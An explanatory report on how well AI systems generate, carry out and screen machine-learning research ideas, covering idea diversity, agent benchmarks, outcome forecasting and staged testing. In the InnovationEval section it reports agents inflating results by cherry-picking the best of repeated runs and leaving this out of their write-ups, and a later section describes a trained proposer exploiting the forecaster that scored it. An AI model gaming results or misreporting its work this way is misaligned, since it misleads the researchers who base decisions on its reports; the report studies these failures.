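A laboratory that asks an AI system for hundreds of proposals also needs them to differ from one another. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas that people and language models draw from the same reading. For each of 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal Nature Communications, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine language models then proposed new ideas from the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted every human and AI idea by motivation and by method, with seven categories for each. In a check on 150 papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

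The models proposed connecting existing work far more often than people did. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of ideas, depending on the model, were motivated by a need to join separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas and 5.1% of human ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the central action in 34.2% of their ideas and 2.4% of human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing a specific part of an existing method, which is roughly what Muon did to the standard optimizer update.

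Chen and colleagues measured the spread of ideas with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 7

where pᵢ is the share of ideas of kind i. H is 1 if all seven kinds are equally common and 0 if every idea is of the same kind. For motivations, human ideas scored 0.926 and the models between 0.550 and 0.758. Raising 7 to the power H turns these scores into an equivalent number of equally common kinds, which is about six for people and between three and four and a half for the models.

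In each of the three families where Chen and colleagues tested two sizes, the larger model had a narrower range of motivations. Longer reasoning also narrowed the range for both models they tried it on, raising the share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Summaries of the full papers did not widen the range either. Individual ideas can still be good when the range is narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly better than the human papers at naming a precise problem to solve, although its motivations were far less varied.

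The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human ideas came from thousands of teams with different skills and histories, and all had passed peer review. Each model had one attempt per set of papers. A fairer test would include the ideas that researchers consider and abandon, which may be much more alike. Chen and colleagues also point out that interactive agents or different prompts might narrow the gap.

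Research agents show a milder version of the same pattern. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared agents' ideas with human papers in the same research areas. On a measure of how far apart ideas are, the agents scored 0.554 and the human papers 0.599, which makes the agents' score 7.5% lower. Ideas from different agent systems were only a little further apart, at 0.572, so collecting proposals from several systems would recover only part of the missing variety. Training may increase variety more. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained to explore less familiar directions. Its score for covering different kinds of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943, although variety alone doesn't show that the extra ideas would work.

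Similar ideas tend to fail together, so a long list of them contains fewer independent chances than its length suggests. The 30 invented proposals described earlier all relied on one untested premise. Each had a 4% chance of working, so they would produce 1.2 successes on average, the same as 30 unrelated proposals with that chance. But the related proposals have only a 20% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 71% for the unrelated ones, because their shared premise has an 80% chance of being wrong. A laboratory that needs one success would have the same chance with between five and six unrelated proposals. Adding 3,000 more proposals based on the same premise would leave the chance at 20%.

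When the premise is right, about six of the 30 proposals work, but they are versions of one improvement. A laboratory that can use every success therefore also loses something, because combining the six rarely helps as much as combining six different improvements would.

None of these studies measured how often similar ideas fail together. Two proposals can both connect separate lines of work and fail for unrelated reasons, so the shares above probably overstate the problem for ideas on different topics. The risk is greater when a laboratory asks for many answers to one question. Two models' ideas from the same set of papers had an average similarity of 0.83, where 1 means identical. Each model's ideas were less similar to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78).

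### A training method that agents could not match

In Si and colleagues' study, people carried out the AI ideas. When a research agent does everything itself, a project can fail because the idea was bad or because the agent tested it badly. The research organisation Epoch AI tested agents on the whole process with InnovationEval, which *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises. The test measures agents against a method that people had recently invented and the agents had never seen. The method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

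OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, with no internet access. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, Sol achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

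Both agents overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of five identical runs will on average score a little more than one standard deviation above the method's true average, so keeping only the best scores can make a useless method look good. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's did not explain them properly.

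This matters for triage because a laboratory may base its next decision on an agent's report. In the worked example, 40% of the winning results from unscreened AI ideas were real. Suppose the agent runs the same test five times and reports a win if any run succeeds. It will catch almost every real improvement, but it will also pass about 23% of the bad ideas instead of 5%. Only about 16% of its reported wins will then be real, and the laboratory would have to repeat most of the work before trusting any of them.

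The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which spoiled the test. Both showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, nor did a model that was given the paper's text. Execution was therefore a problem even for agents that already had a good idea. Ideas were also a problem for the first two agents, since neither came up with anything comparable to SDPO.

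InnovationEval covers only one task so far and has no human control group. SDPO is a success picked from a field where many attempts fail, and a group of people given 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions might have found nothing either. The 15% therefore compares these agents with one good human result, and doesn't measure how often people or AI succeed. Owen and Bye call the results early, say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago, and plan to repeat the test with other papers.

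A somewhat larger test, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), took five well-regarded AI papers, kept their data and baselines, and removed the new method each paper had introduced. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had to devise its own method to beat the baselines. It succeeded in one of 15 runs (about 7%), by a margin of 11.5%. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. In a single run, the agent even did better than the published paper's method. Agents using GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were similarly unreliable. Many of the failures came from execution, including impatience, poor use of time and too much confidence in weak hypotheses. A rare success is still important if a laboratory can recognise it, because a method needs to work only once to be worth adopting.

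### Six days on someone else's question

Beating a baseline is a narrow goal, and a lot of research starts from a question with no agreed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such questions using a method called shadow evaluation. It took the main research questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and people who had written the paper then reviewed the agent's work. One question was whether researchers can separate and control a model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

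The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model calls, a GPU budget and full internet access. The reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the data-alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. The agents also handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing broken GPU machines without help. They went wrong in deciding what to test properly and what to drop within a single project. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. Both relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and both started with their most ambitious idea, so they discarded their best ideas first.

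A negative result from a weak test is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being right, and a quick test would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. A negative result would lower the chance only to 7.6%. The data-alarm agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no detector based on the model's inner workings could do better than ordinary methods, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

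The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. Many of its criticisms matched those of the human reviewers. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, although both had more than half their budget for model calls left at the end. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to disguise results, unlike in InnovationEval, where the agents were trying to raise a score.

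These results have limitations. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. They did not review a human paper under the same conditions, and the two original papers were only submissions. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents' papers were clearly poor, and they released the reviews so that others could judge. They also note that both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection.

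Two papers are also a very small sample. The agents had only six days, while the original projects had much more time and used far more GPU-hours. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra time would have helped, because the agents left money unspent and the main complaints concerned the choice of experiments. That reasoning is fair for these agents, but an agent that used its time better might well benefit from more.

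Another possible cause is the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) argued that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. A bug in the scaffold also forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol found more realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It made no new contribution either. Since two models in two scaffolds failed in similar ways, one bad scaffold probably doesn't explain the failures, though both scaffolds could have lacked the same useful feature.

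The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say this could have affected their choices. Before the runs, they asked 12 collaborators for predictions. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. The collaborators were too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

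AI-written papers have also passed blind review. One of three papers from AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Such disagreement can also lead to good papers being rejected, so a single rejection is weak evidence too.

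### What newer models might change

None of the failed projects above used the strongest models available in December 2026. Kirgis and colleagues write that they could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have hurt its performance in InnovationEval. The team plans further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

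There is already evidence of progress on the skill Opus 4.8 lacked most, designing a series of experiments and learning from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research problems. The newer Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human experts with less compute, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The shadow evaluations' finding of poor experiments may therefore be partly out of date. But Sherburn supplied the problems and a separate agent wrote the code, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5.5 can find a question worth asking or run a whole project alone.

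Better models still fall short on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. These results are only indirect evidence of how well models can invent training methods.

Researchers could test whether newer models also have better ideas by repeating Si and colleagues' experiment with current models and with proposals about training. The original was slow because each idea took a person about 100 hours to carry out. Agents could now do much of that work for both human and AI ideas by writing the code and managing the GPUs, while people choose the tests and check the results. Such a study could be large enough to measure hit rates directly, and it would mainly require compute for the experiments.

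## Can good proposals be told from bad ones before they are run?

Screening proposals requires forecasting the results of experiments, which even experienced researchers find hard. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study preferred the AI-generated ideas on paper, but that preference disappeared after people carried them out. Several groups have since measured forecasting directly by showing a person or a language model the description of an experiment without its result, then checking the forecast against the result.

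### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, and counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one. Both results in a pair came from the same paper, so differences between laboratories' setups could not decide the winner. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included an idea published after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

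The system uses a search agent to split the new idea into components, look for earlier papers on each, summarise them and discard the irrelevant ones. A version of GPT-4.1, *fine-tuned* (trained further) on the 6,000 pairs, then reads both ideas and the summaries and predicts which idea will do better. The earlier papers helped only when the agent read them in full. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning was right 42.0% of the time with no papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of full papers. Fine-tuning helped much more, and the complete system reached 77.0% on the full test set.

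Language models often pick whichever idea comes first, so for these percentages Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the order swapped, and marked inconsistent answers wrong. A model that guessed at random both times would score 25%, so GPT-4.1's score of about 51% before fine-tuning may reflect some skill, though Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than chance.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 25 NLP researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve. The system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, scored 60.0%. Because the sample is small, the system's true accuracy on such pairs could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%.

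The test closest to a laboratory's problem used projects that had never appeared online, taken from Si and colleagues' execution study. The system had to predict whether each new idea, some written by humans and some by AI, would beat its baseline. It was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). The plausible range for its true accuracy is 47% to 78%, so luck could explain the result. A rule that always predicted that the baseline would win would also score well if most of the new ideas failed.

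A forecaster can also do well by reacting to how an idea is written. To check for this, Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference. The system did not favour newer ideas, though it slightly favoured longer descriptions. The researchers also tested 289 other possible biases suggested by a language model, such as a preference for heavier mathematics. On average, the system was 81.3% accurate on pairs where the winner had the feature in question and 68.5% accurate on the remaining pairs. Complexity and specialisation produced some of the larger gaps. The system therefore relies partly on such features, but it was still right most of the time when they favoured the losing idea.

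A small model can learn this kind of forecasting. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) assembled 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on one benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about nine-tenths of the pairs. It then picked the higher-scoring idea in 77.1% of the remaining pairs, up from 20.1% before fine-tuning. GPT-5, without this fine-tuning, scored 61.1% under the same strict scoring rule.

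The small model's skill carried over only partly to other fields. It scored 45.7% on pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, about the same as GPT-5. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, a version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5%, but its reasons were sometimes unfounded, such as preferring an idea for being "more recent" when neither description gave a date. Mule and colleagues have not yet tested their models as part of a working system that generates and selects ideas.

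These accuracies can be compared with the screens in the worked example. Suppose a screen passes a share t of good ideas and a share f of bad ones. Given one good and one bad idea, and tossing a coin when it passes or rejects both, it picks the good one with probability

½ + (t − f)/2

The screen that passed 60% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones would be right 70% of the time. The weakest screen, with which AI ideas were not worth testing, would be right 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues' results, from 64% to 77%, are therefore roughly in the range where screening starts to be worthwhile.

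The comparison is rough, though. The strictest screen in the example produced the most successes when generating ideas took no resources, yet it would be right on only 64% of pairs because it rejected so many good ideas. Accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how many bad ideas reach the top of a long list. Most of the pairs also come from papers and leaderboards, which leave out many failures, whereas most of a laboratory's proposals may fail.

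### Forecasting the size of a gain

A laboratory with a hundred proposals needs to know roughly how much each would gain. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether five recent models could predict this. They collected 288 AI-written ideas for eight small machine-learning competitions, such as predicting taxi fares in New York. To get a spread of results, they asked for improvements half the time and for plausible but harmful changes the other half. Each model saw the current program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

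The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82% of ideas. Its forecasts had an R² of 0.49, meaning they accounted for about half the variation in the real results. If forecasts and results follow bell curves, a model's top-ranked idea will, on average, achieve √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 36% for Kimi K3. The models also showed no sign of favouring their own ideas, which matters because a laboratory may use one model both to write and to screen proposals.

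Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated large effects. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. Even so, a laboratory should scale the model's forecasts down. Sensible forecasts usually fall short of very large results, because part of any such result is luck or something nobody could have foreseen. The laboratory needs to know how large the real change is on average when the model predicts a given size. The published figures imply that it is about 0.8 times the prediction (R² divided by the slope of the fitted line, or 0.49/0.61). A predicted gain of 10 points would then correspond to a real gain of about 8 on average.

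Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar level of skill on AI research problems, using 1,173 experiments from their TasteVal runs. They compared models' predictions with a crude guess that the next score would equal the last one. Models had closed about half the gap between the error of that guess and the unavoidable error from random variation between runs. If the trend since 2024 continued, they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

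### What a forecast saves

The most direct evidence that screening saves compute comes from Meta. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) started with a research agent called AIRA-dojo, which improves a program step by step until its time runs out. At each step, the agent takes its best-scoring program so far, asks a language model for one modification, runs the result and records the score.

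Foster and colleagues changed how the agent chooses each modification. The language model now writes 15 modifications of the same program. A Research Preference Model, which is the same language model with different instructions, compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament. In each match it reads both plans, both programs and the scores of programs the agent has already run. The agent runs only the winner in full. Foster and colleagues chose this design because language models had been unreliable at predicting exact scores in early trials. They settled on 15 candidates because the advantage over a random pick grew with the number of candidates.

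A second version of the Research Preference Model can do pilot runs before it chooses. A *pilot run* is a small, low-compute version of an experiment, used to decide whether to run the full one. These runs were limited to five minutes, so they typically used less data or fewer passes through it.

Foster and colleagues gave the agent ten attempts at each of 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip per attempt. A score of 0 means the worst result by any agent, and 1 means the best published result.

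| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average score | Cost beyond the winner's full run |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | None |
| Tournament, by reading only | 0.711 | About 0.7 hours of model time, outside the 24 hours |
| Tournament, with pilot runs | 0.729 | Pilot runs, inside the 24 hours |
| Run all 15 and keep the best | 0.748 | 14 more full runs per step, outside the 24 hours |

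Running every candidate raised the score by 0.064 but took many times the compute. Choosing by reading alone achieved 42% of that improvement, and adding pilot runs increased this to 70%. The unguided agent needed its full 24 hours to reach 0.684, while the agent that only read reached it in 14.9 hours and the one with pilot runs in 15.5. Here, choosing experiments well helped as much as having 60% more chip time.

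The benefit was uneven. On a randomly chosen task, a guided attempt beat an unguided one about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the plausible range was barely above 50%. Pilot runs raised the average score but not this percentage, so they probably made the wins larger rather than more frequent. Foster and colleagues tested only one language model and one set of tasks. They also assumed that model calls took almost no time. When they counted that time, the score for reading alone fell from 0.711 to 0.708.

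Tests on recorded runs suggest how much pilot runs help. Three leading models picked the better of two candidates between 64.7% and 67.4% of the time when they could only read them. With five minutes of pilot runs, accuracy was 78.5%, and with four hours it was 84.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came in the first five minutes, at least on tasks whose full runs fit on one chip.

A screen trained on the results of real runs may save more. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes one called ForeCritic, which picked the better of two programs 79.4% of the time. It made three research agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, with similar or better scores. ForeCritic predicts only which program will win, while the model in *MLE-World* (2026) predicts everything a program would output, including error messages and scores, using little enough computing power to check many candidates. *Predict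 the Reward, Not the World* argues that these detailed predictions add no evidence about which program is better, and that their errors can misdirect a search.

### Learning from past experiments

Researchers at a company remember which changes to its models worked and which failed. A language model can use the same experience if its prompt includes records of those experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They used 2,653 experiments, which took 171,862 GPU-hours in total, an average of 65 each. The experiments covered nine settings, including pretraining small language models, reinforcement learning for coding, and making a finished model answer faster.

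The forecaster, called a Research World Model, is an ordinary language model with no extra training, Claude Opus 5 in most tests. It predicts how much a proposed change would improve the result, based on a description of the setting, the change itself and, in some tests, the records of earlier experiments.

Wang and colleagues measured its forecasts in two ways. *Rank correlation* compares the predicted order of the proposals with the real order. For n proposals without ties, it is

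ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a proposal's predicted place and its real place. It is 1 if the two orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If a model ranks five proposals A, B, C, D, E and the real order is B, A, C, E, D, then four proposals are off by one place and ρ is 0.8.

*Selection regret* is the gain from the best proposal available minus the gain from the best one chosen. If the best of 16 proposals would improve a score by 10 points and the best of the three chosen improves it by 8, the regret is 2 points. The measure suits a laboratory that needs one good result from each batch, because the other two choices can fail without adding to the regret.

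The table shows both measures for the five settings where the records came from the same setting as the new proposals. Regret is for choosing 3 of 16 proposals. The two pretraining rows give regret in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Setting | Rank correlation, without → with records | Regret, random choice | Regret, without records | Regret, with records |
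|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 100 million parameters | 0.62 → 0.90 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Pretraining, diffusion model | 0.46 → 0.78 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Post-training for mathematics (percentage points) | 0.43 → 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding (percentage points) | 0.48 → 0.62 | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Faster answers (tokens per second) | 0.54 → 0.88 | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

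On average, records raised the rank correlation from 0.506 to 0.774 and cut regret by 58.2%. In the two pretraining settings, though, the language model's general knowledge removed most of the regret without records. For the 100-million-parameter model, regret fell from 13.2 to 2.8 without records and to 0.7 with them. A laboratory would struggle to notice that extra improvement of 2.1 in any single batch, because retraining the unchanged model from different random starting points gave scores with a standard deviation of 5.4.

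Small advantages can add up over a longer project. Wang and colleagues simulated eight rounds of research on the same model, with 16 new proposals and three experiments in each round. Starting with records from that setting raised the best gain found by 15.8% on average, though they repeated the simulation only five times.

Records mattered more than the choice of language model. The rank correlations of 13 models in the 100-million-parameter setting ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without. Asking Claude Opus 5 to reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 0.89.

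These forecasts are cheap. Scoring 16 proposals cost about $6.30, compared with about $127 for a typical experiment. Scoring the 352 AI proposals in the worked example at that rate would cost about $140, while paying an expert to read each for an hour would cost $35,000.

### When experience points the wrong way

Companies change their models often, so their records will rarely match the next experiment exactly. Wang and colleagues also tested forecasts based only on records from other settings. They gave 244 records from four pretraining settings to Claude Opus 5 and asked it about proposals in a fifth setting. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and the average regret fell by 52.2%, though regret did not fall in one of the five settings.

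Such records can mislead, as they did with the optimizer Muon. Wang and colleagues compared the language model with nearest neighbours, a simple statistical method that finds the most similar past experiments and predicts the middle of their results. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so the method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve one setting, Nanochat, by 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would do worse by 0.035, presumably because the description of the setting included the optimizer Nanochat was using.

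The same problem affected other proposals for Nanochat. Choosing three of 16 by nearest neighbours gave a regret of 15.3 thousandths of a bit per byte, nearly twice the 8.3 from choosing at random. The language model's regret was 4.9 without any records and 2.2 with the same records that the nearest-neighbour method used. Records from other settings therefore helped the language model, which could account for differences between settings, but made the nearest-neighbour choices worse, because that method only matched similar changes.

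A laboratory's records can become outdated in the same way. If the lab switches from AdamW to Muon, an old result showing that Muon helped no longer means that the next version of Muon will help. Each record should therefore include the experiment's full starting recipe, the change and the result.

### Private experiment logs

If records improve forecasts this much, a company's archive of past experiments is valuable. It also makes AI-written proposals more useful, because a company that can reject more of the bad ones can consider many more. Two companies with the same proposal-writing AI system and the same number of chips could therefore get very different results if their archives differ.

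A competitor's cost of building such an archive depends on the size of the experiments. Wang and colleagues used 320 records to forecast results for the 100-million-parameter model. Based on the average computing time per experiment in that setting, those records took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or $17,000 at their price of $3 per hour. If each experiment used 4,000 GPU-hours, like many of Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests, the same number of records would take 1.28 million GPU-hours and cost almost $4 million. A large AI company accumulates such records through its ordinary work. A university would have to pay to produce them, because published papers often leave out the changes that failed.

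Wang and colleagues warn that their methods could concentrate advantages in organisations with large archives. They recommend keeping records of unsuccessful experiments as well as successful ones.

Public logs could narrow the difference. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the first fifth of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. Adding records of related runs cut the forecasting error by 39% for *loss curves*, which track a model's prediction error during training. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on public logs matched the best large model on those curves, but not on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning. All the forecasters lost most of their skill on runs that volunteers had shared with only sparse measurements, and none could reliably spot a run that was going to fail.

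### Proposals that exploit the screen

A screen for proposals may become less accurate once an AI system starts writing proposals to pass it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they trained a language model to propose better experiments. They used reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every proposal. They estimated that scoring proposals with real experiments could require 25,600 training runs and about 1.15 million GPU-hours, so they used a Research World Model's forecasts instead.

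Training rewarded whatever the forecaster rated highly, including proposals that it overrated. As new proposals grew less like those in its records, its forecasts became less reliable. When the records were not updated, the forecaster eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues paused training at intervals, ran some of the proposals with the highest forecasts and added the results to the records. With these updates, the forecaster kept most of its accuracy.

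Lin and colleagues tested proposals from the trained model, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, in real experiments. On standard language models, its proposals brought an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 6.2 for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6-sol when it had 300 experimental records to consult. However, 39% of the trained model's proposals made the result worse, compared with 30% of GPT-6-sol's, so a laboratory that judged the two by hit rate alone would have chosen GPT-6-sol despite its smaller average gain.

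A company that trains its idea generator on its screen's scores should therefore set aside some experiment compute for checking the screen. The highest-scoring proposals are the most useful to check, because the company would run many of them anyway and any overrated ideas will be concentrated among them.

### Small models and unusual ideas

Nearly all this evidence comes from small experiments. The standard language models that Wang and colleagues pretrained had 100 million to 190 million parameters, and the largest model in their post-training tests had 7 billion. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes. A screen could predict the results of such runs perfectly and still choose a method that fails on a large model, as Muon at first did. A good screen would also save the most computing power on large-model experiments.

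The proposals were mostly familiar as well. Wang and colleagues asked about changes to a fixed starting recipe, such as a different learning-rate schedule or a modified optimizer. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature and classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. Forecasters have therefore rarely been tested on truly unusual proposals.

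A screen that learns from past experiments might undervalue proposals that resemble none of them. If most of the gain comes from a few exceptional ideas, as it did in Bing's A/B tests, the screen could be right about nearly every ordinary proposal and still lose much of the gain by rejecting the exceptional ones.

Nobody appears to have tested directly for this bias. Wen and colleagues came closest when they checked whether their system favoured entirely new ideas over small changes to existing methods, and found no serious problem. In a related check, accuracy was 81.6% when the winning idea put more emphasis on new conceptual frameworks and 61.2% when it did not, which suggests a preference for novelty. *HindSight* (2026) also found that language models overrated ideas that sounded new. Ideas they gave high novelty scores tended to have less in common with later published research.

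Neither result settles the question. Wen and colleagues drew these pairs from conference papers, so every new idea in them had already convinced its inventors and reviewers. *HindSight* counts an idea as successful if it resembles later publications, a measure that could miss ideas too unusual for anyone else to pursue. A language model could easily overrate ideas that only sound original and underrate truly original ones.

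A direct test would compare how often a screen rejects unusual proposals that worked and ordinary proposals that worked. Finding enough successful proposals by running rejected ones would take a lot of computing power. In the worked example, only 2% of rejected AI ideas would have succeeded, so 100 runs would use the laboratory's entire monthly budget of 10,000 GPU-hours and find about two successes.

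Testing models on past discoveries would take less computing power. Researchers could take a model whose knowledge ends before a discovery and ask it to rank that discovery among the rival proposals of the time. For example, they could test GPT-4.1 on Muon, because the model's knowledge ends in June 2024 and Muon entered the speedrun's records that October. The test would need dozens of such cases and descriptions of rival ideas that failed, which are most likely to be in the private logs of AI companies.

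## How far can small, cheap runs stand in for large ones?

Even a good screen can leave a laboratory with more promising proposals than it can test in full. Pilot runs, which use a smaller model or run for a shorter time, can shorten the list further if they rank the proposals in roughly the same order as full runs would.

### Narrowing the field in stages

The *successive halving* algorithm gives every candidate the same small compute budget, drops the worst, gives the survivors a larger budget, and repeats until one is left. The original version keeps half the candidates each round, and later versions often keep only a third or a quarter.

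Suppose a laboratory has 16 proposals and a full test takes 64 GPU-hours. It runs all 16 for 4 GPU-hours each, the four that score highest for 16 each, and the top scorer of those four for 64. Each stage uses 64 GPU-hours, so the total is 192, compared with 1,024 for testing all 16 in full. If the proposal that is actually best survives each of the two cuts with probability 0.8, it reaches the full test 64% of the time.

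The same 192 GPU-hours would be enough to fully test three proposals picked at random, which would include the best one only 19% of the time. The staged contest does better as long as the best proposal survives each cut more than 43% of the time. It is especially useful when AI systems supply plenty of proposals. With 80 proposals, fully testing 16 picked at random would take 1,024 GPU-hours and include the best one 20% of the time. Five staged contests could cover all 80 in slightly fewer GPU-hours and keep the best one 64% of the time.

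The laboratory rarely knows in advance how long the first runs should be. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) show in *Hyperband* that an early comparison of two training curves is certain to be right only once each curve's distance from its own final value is less than half the gap between the two final values. First runs therefore need to be longer when curves level off slowly or final results differ only a little, and the laboratory can then test fewer proposals with the same compute.

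Their algorithm, Hyperband, hedges by running several successive-halving contests with different starting budgets per candidate. The user sets R, the most compute any candidate can get, and η, the factor by which each cut reduces the number of candidates. There are S + 1 contests, numbered from S down to 0, where S is log R / log η rounded down. Contest s starts with (S + 1)ηˢ/(s + 1) candidates, rounded up, and initially gives each one R/ηˢ units of compute. For example, if one unit is 4 GPU-hours, R is 16 units and η is 4, there are three contests.

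| Contest | First runs | Second runs | Third run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 16 at 4 GPU-hours | 4 at 16 | 1 at 64 | 192 |
| s = 1 | 6 at 16 | 1 at 64 | None | 160 |
| s = 0 | 3 at 64 | None | None | 192 |

The first contest is the example above. The last makes no cuts, which protects the laboratory if small runs turn out not to predict the results of large ones. For this reason, as *DEHB* (2021) notes, Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than testing candidates at random. Li and colleagues used Hyperband to choose training settings, and it was 5 to 30 times faster than popular methods that use a statistical model to pick the next setting. But the guarantee covers only performance at R. If R is a test on a small model, Hyperband cannot show whether the winner also works on a large one.

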